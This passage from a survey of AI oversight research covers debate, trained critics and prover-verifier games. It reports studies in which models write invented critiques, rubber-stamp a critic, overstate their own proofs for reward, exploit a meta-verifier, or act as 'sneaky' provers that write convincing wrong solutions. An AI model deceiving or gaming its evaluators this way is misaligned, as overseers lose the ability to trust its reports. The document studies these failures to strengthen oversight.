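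In the three pairings that improved, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged on 94% to 99% of problems and had no measurable effect on macro-F1. For a judge that only has to label a solution, one written critique was as useful as a full debate and took less compute. These experiments did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues infer two conditions for debate to help from the first five pairings. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. They compared the accuracy of the critic's decision to agree or disagree with a solution against the accuracy of the judge's verdict after reading only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the pairings where debate helped, but slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller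 Qwen pairing. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that ability alone was not enough.

The judge must also check the critic's statement rather than just summarise it. The researchers reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. With a critic present, the judges that benefited did this 91% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did it in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one.

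Five pairings provide only limited support for these conditions. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone. The three that improved also used the most capable models. Ranking the pairings by an unrelated quantity would put these three on top one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also considered two other explanations that did not fit, which made it more likely that they would find one that fit by chance. They call the first condition a hypothesis that their results support, not an established law.

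A test that changed only the judge gives better evidence for the first condition. The researchers took the finished code debates of the larger Qwen pairing and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had acted as generator and critic. Given only the solution, the new judge had a macro-F1 of 80.1, compared with 66.1 for the old one. After debate it scored 83.7, hardly more than the old judge's 83.3. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because a judge that can already detect the errors has less to gain from a critic.

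Results for the same pairing depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and to work through an example before ruling. When the researchers removed these and two related instructions, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4, while debate gained little. In some debates under the original prompt, the judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and used them to reject solutions that both debaters considered correct. Without these instructions, debate's advantage was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues regard as the more reliable estimate. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

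### What the mathematics results change

On mathematics, debate again beat consultancy with the larger Qwen models, and this time with the gpt-oss models too. Elasky and colleagues therefore count five successes in eight pairings. But on these problems, judges did 7 to 11 points worse with the consultant's explanations than with the solution alone. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that the explanations led judges to agree with wrong solutions.

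A judge that sees only the solution is the more demanding baseline, because a developer can leave the explanations out. Full debate beat this baseline in four of the eight pairings, by about 5 to 19 points. The gpt-oss judge did no better on mathematics after debate (74.6) than with the solution alone (75.0), and the smaller Qwen judge did worse.

The later analysis also casts doubt on the second condition. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues now say that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, although the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves. This would explain why, in the three pairings that first improved,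 the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. Rubber stamping is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the earlier transcripts, but a judge may work through a problem and still adopt the critic's answer. The checking rates given above cover only correct verdicts, so they do not show how often a judge checked a wrong critic and was still misled. The critic and judge also always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

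Julian Michael, who led the experiment with human debaters at New York University, raised two objections in a comment on this work. The first was that macro-F1 is higher for judges whose verdicts are evenly split. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge that accepts at random half the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts at random 90% of the time has about 0.40. The researchers replied that random judges with the acceptance rates seen on code would differ by only about one point, compared with the 14 points they measured. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge labels correctly, which an even split does not raise. It improved by 13 to 14 points in the three original successes and by about 6 points in the two on mathematics.

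Michael also objected that a critic that can agree is not an adversary, so the experiment tests a more elaborate way of grading. The researchers accept that their game is not adversarial. Their critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and rarely invented faults. A critic that earns no reward for a false objection is easier to trust than the one Irving and colleagues proposed, which earns reward whenever the judge rejects an answer.

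Some apparent failures of debate may come from errors in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks. After debate, the judge accepted 90% of the solutions that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. An automated review found problems in 646 of the tasks. In one, the instructions specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but the test required one date fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions, the judge agreed with them, and the benchmark counted the verdict as an error.

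### People who know little about the subject

The experiments so far used models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, and were told not to look anything up. Each participant did only one session.

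The researchers also asked participants which of two general claims about the subject they believed, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. They kept the groups roughly balanced between people with correct and mistaken beliefs, so that a debate could either correct a participant's error or introduce one.

| Human judges | People | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
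| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

All three p-values are adjusted for multiple tests. The first compares the same people before and after a debate. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. A change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect. But the 92 people's accuracy after a debate was 57.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 67%, so it was still not clearly better than guessing.

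The first p-value also does not compare debate with consultancy. A significant change in one group and no significant change in the other does not establish a difference between them. By a rough calculation from the published figures, final accuracy after debate was between 6 points lower and 24 points higher than after consultancy. Accuracy improved by about 2 to 36 points more with debate, but this range is not adjusted for multiple tests, and the debate group started ten points lower. The results favour debate, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Consultancy clearly raised people's average confidence, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, without making them more accurate.

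The second row of the table reports a test of whether the benefit carries over to other questions. Participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit does carry over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the first group, but their statistics do not establish this. The p-value of 1.0 comes from comparing 58.4% with chance, and gives no evidence that these participants did better than guessing. The interval of 49% to 67% is also compatible with a real effect. Finding no difference between the two debate groups is weak evidence that they are equal, since the interval for that difference extends from 15 points lower to 13 points higher.

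Combining people's verdicts gave the best results. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028). Letting people discuss the debate with each other made them more confident but no more accurate.

### The same debates with model judges

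Model judges knew more about these subjects from the start, and debate affected them inconsistently.

| Model judge | Correct before | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

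Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The other two small open models also became less accurate, but not significantly.

Carro and colleagues instructed the judge models to adopt a mistaken belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 8% of the time, down from 13%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may simply have been following instructions.

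The difference between people and models may come more from knowledge than from reasoning. In a debate about whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, one debater told the judge that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A participant may not have known this, while a language model has probably read it many times. Although the researchers hid no information from the judges, the debate supplied people with facts, much as quotations did in the QuALITY experiments. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate helps more when it provides missing information than when the judge has to give up a belief. No software checked the debaters' facts in these sessions, so the judges had to take them on trust.

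### Strong prior beliefs and the debaters' own views

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many more people have firm opinions than on mirror molecules or exascale computers. They divided judges into those who held the mainstream view and those who were sceptical of it, and found that debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues modelled their later experiment partly on this one and compare the results. Human judges gained less from debate in the earlier experiment, though they were also more accurate to begin with. Model judges given human-like personas were more accurate than both people and models without personas, whereas the models that Carro and colleagues instructed to hold a belief were about as accurate as people. Accuracy seems to depend a great deal on how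 a researcher gives a model its beliefs, which makes such models doubtful substitutes for people with convictions.

A debater's own beliefs may also affect how persuasive it is. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., October 2025) reports this as its main result, based on subjective questions, which have no agreed answer. If this also holds for factual questions, a debate between copies of one model will favour whatever that model believes. This helps the judge when the model is right, but when the model holds a misconception, the debater assigned the true answer argues less persuasively, and debate may strengthen the error it was meant to expose.

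The 2025 study also found that judges could be biased towards whichever debater spoke second and had seen the other's argument. In 2026, Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write simultaneously and showed each debate in both orders. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found similar accuracy with simultaneous and alternating turns, but this is compatible with such a bias. The bias helps the true answer when its defender speaks second and harms it otherwise, so the effects can cancel out in the average. A debater rewarded for winning could still benefit from the bias.

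### Which judges benefit

Judges seem to gain most from debate when they miss errors that the critic can find but can follow the critic's explanation. The weakest models, Gemma 7B in 2024 and Gemma-3-4B in 2026, could not follow the critic's explanations well enough. Judges about as strong as the critic gained little or were misled. A judge's ability to solve a problem is a poor guide to how well it judges solutions with a critic's help. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet with a critic's help it judged solutions better than any other judge. Checking a proposed rule against a puzzle's grid can be far easier than discovering the rule.

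Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test whether the critic outperforms the judge on the intended kind of task, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on debate. The first test requires problems with known answers. On problems that nobody can grade, developers have to assume that a critic that outperformed the judge on gradable problems still does.

The results also apply only to the critic as it was when tested, and none of these experiments trained the debaters against the judge. The dishonest debaters were models that developers had trained to be honest and then told to defend a falsehood, and Elasky and colleagues asked their critics for their real opinion. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues came closest to training by having debaters write four versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. This did not noticeably change the judges' accuracy,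 but it is an even weaker substitute for training than the choice among 16 arguments that Khan and colleagues used. A judge that adopts its critic's opinion does well while the critic is sincere, but if the critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, it can earn that reward by making false objections.

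## Critics trained to write out the flaw, and the faults they invent

Researchers have also trained critics specifically to find and describe flaws. Such a critic may learn to write *spurious critiques*, which persuade the judge even though the answer is correct or the alleged flaw does not exist. To discourage this, researchers have used human ratings, planted errors, answer keys and automatic fact-checks.

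### Detecting a flaw and describing it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. The models learned by imitating human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning.

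To test whether the critiques were useful, the researchers asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some reviewers also saw up to eight model-written critiques. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Reviewers found these flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them (each figure has a standard error of about 5 points). The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. Assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

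Only the hidden flaws had anything like a ground truth. For the other flaws, Saunders and colleagues warn that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good summary from a sound critique of a bad one.

The same models could write an answer, estimate the probability that an answer was flawed, and describe a flaw. To compare these abilities, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and measured how good the selected answer was.

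| Ability | How the selection works |
|---|---|
| Generating an answer | No selection, so the measure is the average quality of the answers |
| Telling that an answer is flawed | The model's own estimate picks the answer less likely to be flawed |
| Stating the flaw | The model criticises each answer, and a person picks the one with the less serious valid criticism |

On summaries, the model's own estimates picked better answers than its critiques did, so the model was detecting some flaws that it did not usefully describe. This gap was about the same for small and large models. Estimates also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Critiques have one advantage in this comparison because the checker discards invalid ones, so the model can try objections it is unsure about.

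A model might detect a flaw without reporting it for several reasons. Its estimate that a summary is flawed may rest on a clue that is not itself a flaw, such as the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor. It may also have learned a pattern that it cannot put into words. And a critic that learns by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that none of the people it imitates would have written, even if it has the relevant knowledge.

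### Planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews Python code written by ChatGPT. Its critiques quote parts of the program and comment on each. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir", and checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in any other directory whose name began the same way would also pass. It then criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task did not rule that out.

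Human ratings alone were a poor basis for training because contractors comparing two critiques of ordinary code often disagreed about which was better and could not easily check obscure claims. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors tested each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

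The contractors then gave several critiques of the altered program an overall rating each. They also recorded whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained trivial or invented complaints. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and trained CriticGPT to score highly on it, as in standard RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in the team's automated tests.

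For comparison, human contractors reviewed the same kind of code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and raters who did not know the source preferred its critiques of these programs to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. But a person had already caught those bugs, so the result is weak evidence about the flaws that people overlook, which are the ones that lead to false acceptances.

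Another experiment looked for overlooked flaws in ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the critic's arguments may have swayed some reviewers.

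In the most direct test, contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find these solutions but sampled only one critique of each. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection create a similar imbalance, because the generator gets many attempts at each question.

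McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models only to estimate whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can therefore reveal flaws that a model misses when it gives only a yes-or-no estimate.

### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. This is a trade-off between *recall*, the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and *precision*, the share of its reports that are real. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. CriticGPT produced fewer trivial and invented complaints than ChatGPT, but both produced far more than human reviewers did.

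CriticGPT's developers can adjust the balance after training, by changing how they search for a critique:

1. The program makes the critic begin by quoting part of the answer, and samples four continuations.
2. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each.
3. After four rounds, it has 28 critiques of various lengths, and it returns the one with the highest value of

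reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes four. If each quoted passage adds λ = 0.2 to the score, the totals are 2.4 and 2.2, so the search returns the first critique. With λ = 0.4, the totals are 2.8 and 3.0, so it returns the second. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which produced critiques with two to five quoted passages on average. Higher values made critiques more complete but also added more spurious claims.

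The CriticGPT researchers do not know which value would be best for training a generator. To find out, they would have had to collect human ratings and train a generator separately for each value, which was too expensive. For the same reason, they did not test whether CriticGPT's assistance leads to a better generator at all.

A human reviewer can improve the trade-off between completeness and invented complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer trivial or invented complaints, and they were much more complete than critiques people wrote alone.

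### Rewarding only feedback that helps

Another option is to reward the critic when its feedback leads the generator to a correct answer. An invented fault should then earn little, because it doesn't help the generator. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Critique-RL*, an ICLR paper, that this reward is not enough. In their setup, a critic judges an answer to a maths problem and gives feedback, and a generator that is not being trained revises the answer. The experimenters check both the original and revised answers against an answer key.

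They first tried three rewards based on the revision:

| Reward for the critic | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the revised answer is correct, otherwise 0 | Too cautious: few correct answers spoiled, but few wrong ones repaired |
| Correctness of the revised answer minus correctness of the original | Too cautious in the same way |
| 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a correct one correct, otherwise 0 | Too aggressive: more wrong answers repaired, but more correct ones spoiled |

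It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects, because they differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critic cannot change. Under the third, the critic loses only 0.2 for spoiling a correct answer and gains 1 for repairing a wrong one, so advice that spoils four correct answers for every wrong one it repairs still increases the critic's reward.

Under each of the three rewards, the critic became better at recognising one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the indirect reward, which depends on what the generator does next rather than on whether the critic's verdict was right.

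The solution trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns reward only when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. In the second, it also earns reward for correct revisions, along with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a critic with three billion parameters reached the right verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best earlier method that used only the revised answers. Removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered the critic's accuracy to 77.7%.

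The generator's accuracy after revision improved much less, from 46.1% with the earlier method to 48.6%. Even when the critic correctly marks an answer as wrong, the generator may not be able to fix it. For a judge that only has to accept or reject an answer, the improvement in verdicts matters more.

However, a critic that correctly calls an answer wrong receives the full verdict reward even if it invented the error it describes.

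### A second check on the critique

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a *verifier*, a model that accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). This verifier also lists the issues in a proof before scoring it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs on the same scale to provide training data.

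At first, the verifier's reward depended only on the format of its response and on its score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, then

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This penalises false alarms about correct proofs, since a verifier that gives 0 to a proof that deserves 1 earns nothing. But a verifier that gives 0 to a proof that deserves 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the reason.

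Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's critiques too. A second model, the *meta-verifier*, learned from these scores to judge whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The verifier's reward became

format reward × score reward × critique quality,

where the meta-verifier supplies the quality score. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported entirely by invented issues now earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices. Average critique quality on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

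The scores of 0.85 and 0.96 came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to earn high scores from it. Some of the increase could therefore come from critiques that exploit the meta-verifier's errors. Ratings from experts who did not supply the meta-verifier's training data would be stronger evidence.

### A generator that has to assess itself

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier as the judge to train a generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The generator could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but it was less strict than the verifier when evaluating its own work.

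They changed the reward so that the generator also had to assess itself accurately. After each proof, it writes a critique and a score in the verifier's format. If the format is correct, the reward is

0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment.

The accuracy is the score reward defined above multiplied by the quality of the self-critique, with the verifier's score replacing the expert's. These are the highest rewards the generator can earn in six cases:

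| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that fails to prove a theorem can still get a reward of 0.24 by reporting the failure, but it gets nothing if it claims success. A correct proof gets a much higher reward, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

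This rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is correct can receive 1. So the verifier must keep finding flaws as the generator improves, and it needs newly labelled proofs to train on.

Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If the meta-verifier confirms no problems, the proof receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that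 its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Repeated analysis helps with flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally, but a flaw that it never finds leads to a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the same flaw.

Human experts graded the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results required an extensive search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. They are good evidence that the whole system works, but they do not show how much the second check contributed.

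### One objection, checked from outside

*RLAC* (2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, which is closer to the original debate game because the generator and the critic have opposing rewards. The critic names one requirement that the answer is likely to violate, such as a fact in a biography or a test that a program should pass, and an external validator checks only that requirement. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and the generator gets the reverse. The objective is the debate game's max–min formula, with J as the validator's result instead of a judge's opinion.

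In one experiment, the generator wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator was FactScore, a tool that checks facts against Wikipedia. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter generator tested on 50 people who were not in the training set.

| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct | Validator checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
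| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Adversarial critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's main benefit over checking every fact was that it needed fewer checks, since accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. The accuracy figures also came from FactScore, so they leave out any errors the generator learned to make that FactScore can't detect. The number of checks doesn't include the computation needed to train and run the critic, a second model that writes several objections to each biography.

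On code, the method raised one generator's average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a full set of tests raised it to 55.9. The method ran 192,000 tests, 97.5% fewer than the roughly 7.86 million run with the full set. Much of this reduction came from training on 2,000 problems rather than about 22,000, but the method also ran fewer tests per problem, 96 rather than roughly 357.

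The critic has to keep learning. When the experimenters froze it, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In the biography task, a smaller generator trained against a frozen critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right than one trained against a learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%). But it did so by writing less. It produced 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 for the generator trained against the learning critic.

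Even the learning critic was often wrong. By the sixteenth round, about 60% of the facts it challenged were correct, compared with 81% for the frozen critic. A better generator leaves fewer errors to find, and the critic must challenge something in every biography. These false alarms did little harm because the validator looked up each fact. A judge without access to Wikipedia might have accepted some of them.

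### What makes a false alarm costly

Suppose a critic earns 1 for a sound objection, loses c for a false one and gets 0 for staying silent. If the objection is sound with probability p, raising it pays on average when

p > c / (1 + c).

If false objections carry no penalty, any objection with some chance of being sound is worth raising. If the penalty is c times the reward for a sound objection, the critic should object only when it is more than 50% sure at c = 1, and more than 80% sure at c = 4. In *RLAC*, a false objection earns zero rather than a negative reward, but the critic still has reason to avoid one because it can raise only one objection.

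A developer can set the penalty c freely, but applying it requires finding out which objections are false. If the judge's opinion decides this, p becomes the probability that the judge believes the objection. The critic then gains by becoming more persuasive, as in training without labels, where spurious critiques can emerge. *RLAC* tests the validator's importance directly by replacing its results with random verdicts. After training with these verdicts, the share of correct facts was 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% from before training.

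Every source of truth in these experiments covers only some flaws. An answer key cannot reveal a bad argument for a correct answer, and Wikipedia can be used to check only the facts it contains. CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain, a case they did not study. A critic that must name one checkable fault would have the same difficulty with an obfuscated argument.

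Planted errors are useful because whoever plants them knows where they are, even in work that is otherwise hard to check. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant them, which should produce errors more like those that models make on their own. Researchers have similarly trained verifiers on solutions that a model made wrong on purpose.

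## Training a verifier on deliberately wrong solutions

In a *prover-verifier game*, the opponent, called the prover, writes wrong solutions that look correct, and a verifier learns to reject them. The game includes no criticism of the solutions, and once trained, the verifier judges new ones without an opponent.

The game borrows from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a trusted checker with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that may lie. People design the checking procedure for these proofs by hand, but Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained neural networks to discover one.

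### Completeness and soundness

A verifier is *complete* if it accepts correct solutions. It is *sound* if it accepts no wrong solution, whichever generator wrote it. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if z is a correct solution to problem x and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts z and 0 if it rejects it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define the two properties roughly as follows:

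- Completeness: there is a helpful generator g such that correct(x, g(x)) = v(x, g(x)) = 1 for every problem x.
- Soundness: for every generator g′ and every problem x, if correct(x, g′(x)) = 0, then v(x, g′(x)) = 0.

A verifier is complete if it accepts every correct solution, and sound if its false acceptance rate is zero against every generator. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

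Trained networks satisfy neither condition exactly, so Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, allow a probability ε_c of not accepting a case that should be accepted and a probability ε_s of accepting one that should not. They require ε_c + ε_s < 1, which rules out a verifier that decides by coin toss, because its error rates add up to exactly 1.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

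In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the generator earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. The outcome depends on which of them commits to a strategy first. In the theorem on prover-estimator debate, the generator commits first.

Anil and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the simplest version, the generator sees the bit and sends either its true value or a blank. The verifier sees only the message and states a probability p that the bit is 1. The generator gains when p is high. The message "1" works like a valid proof of the claim that the bit is 1, since the generator can send it only when that claim is true.

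Suppose the verifier first commits to the rule "answer that the bit is 1 only if the message is '1'". The generator's best response is to send "1" whenever it can. When the bit is 0, no message helps the generator, so the verifier is always right.

Suppose the generator commits first. Its loss in this game is −ln p, averaged over both values of the bit. If it commits to sending "1" whenever possible, the verifier learns that any other message means 0. With p at 99% in one case and 1% in the other, the generator's average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If it commits to sending only blanks, the verifier can do no better than p = 50%, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. The generator therefore does best by revealing nothing. This result depends on the logarithm, which makes the loss large when the verifier confidently rejects. If the generator's reward were simply p, both strategies would average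 0.5.

There are eight possible orders, depending on who commits first and when the players see the question.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the generator and before seeing the question (two orders) | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both commit at the same time, then see the question | The good strategies are an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the generator |
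| Generator commits, then the verifier, then both see the question | The generator hides what it knows |
| Verifier sees the question before it commits (four orders) | The verifier can fix its answer to that one question without learning to check anything |

The theorem behind the first row shows that the incentives lead to a complete and sound verifier, assuming one is among the available strategies. It doesn't show that a limited model can be such a verifier. The theorem also restricts the players, for example by requiring the generator's message to be a fixed function of the question. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without such restrictions, for some problems, reaching a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

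In practice, Anil and colleagues alternated between updating the two networks, with five verifier updates for every generator update in the hidden-bit task. To test the result, they froze the verifier and kept training the generator against it, or searched directly for messages that it would accept. The verifier trained in the game still rejected every case where the bit was 0. A verifier trained with a cooperative generator, which had always argued for the true answer, rejected none of them. (The paper's tables call this measure precision, but a verifier that accepts all the true cases cannot have a precision of zero, so the figures must be the share of false cases rejected.)

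The results were almost the same on a second task, where the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in a small image but could look at only part of it. The generator gave it a location to look at. Even a verifier with perfect accuracy in training may have learned only to rely on the generator.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the game to language models in 2024. They used models from the GPT-4 family with light extra training on written mathematics. In the main run, pretraining the generator had taken about 1,000 times as much computation as pretraining the verifier. The problems came from GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, and from a set of about 100,000 similar ones written by ChatGPT. A program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one.

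Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. In the first round, its examples came from the original generator. In later rounds, some came from generators trained in earlier rounds.
2. The researchers froze the verifier and trained the generator against it with reinforcement learning. For each problem, a prompt assigned the generator either a helpful or a sneaky role.

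Both models restarted from their original parameters in every round, so only the verifier's collection of examples carried over. If the sneaky generator found a trick in one round, the next verifier trained on solutions that used it, and the generator had to find a new one. The verifier always committed first, as in the theory.

The reward depends on the verifier's score, measured relative to the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

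| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or wrong | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

Under this rule, a helpful generator is penalized more for a correct solution that scores below average than for a wrong one that scores 0.8 above average. This departs from the researchers' theorem, which requires the helpful generator's reward to put correctness first. They tried such a reward, but it worked less well. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. A very small classifier could indeed distinguish the two throughout that training.

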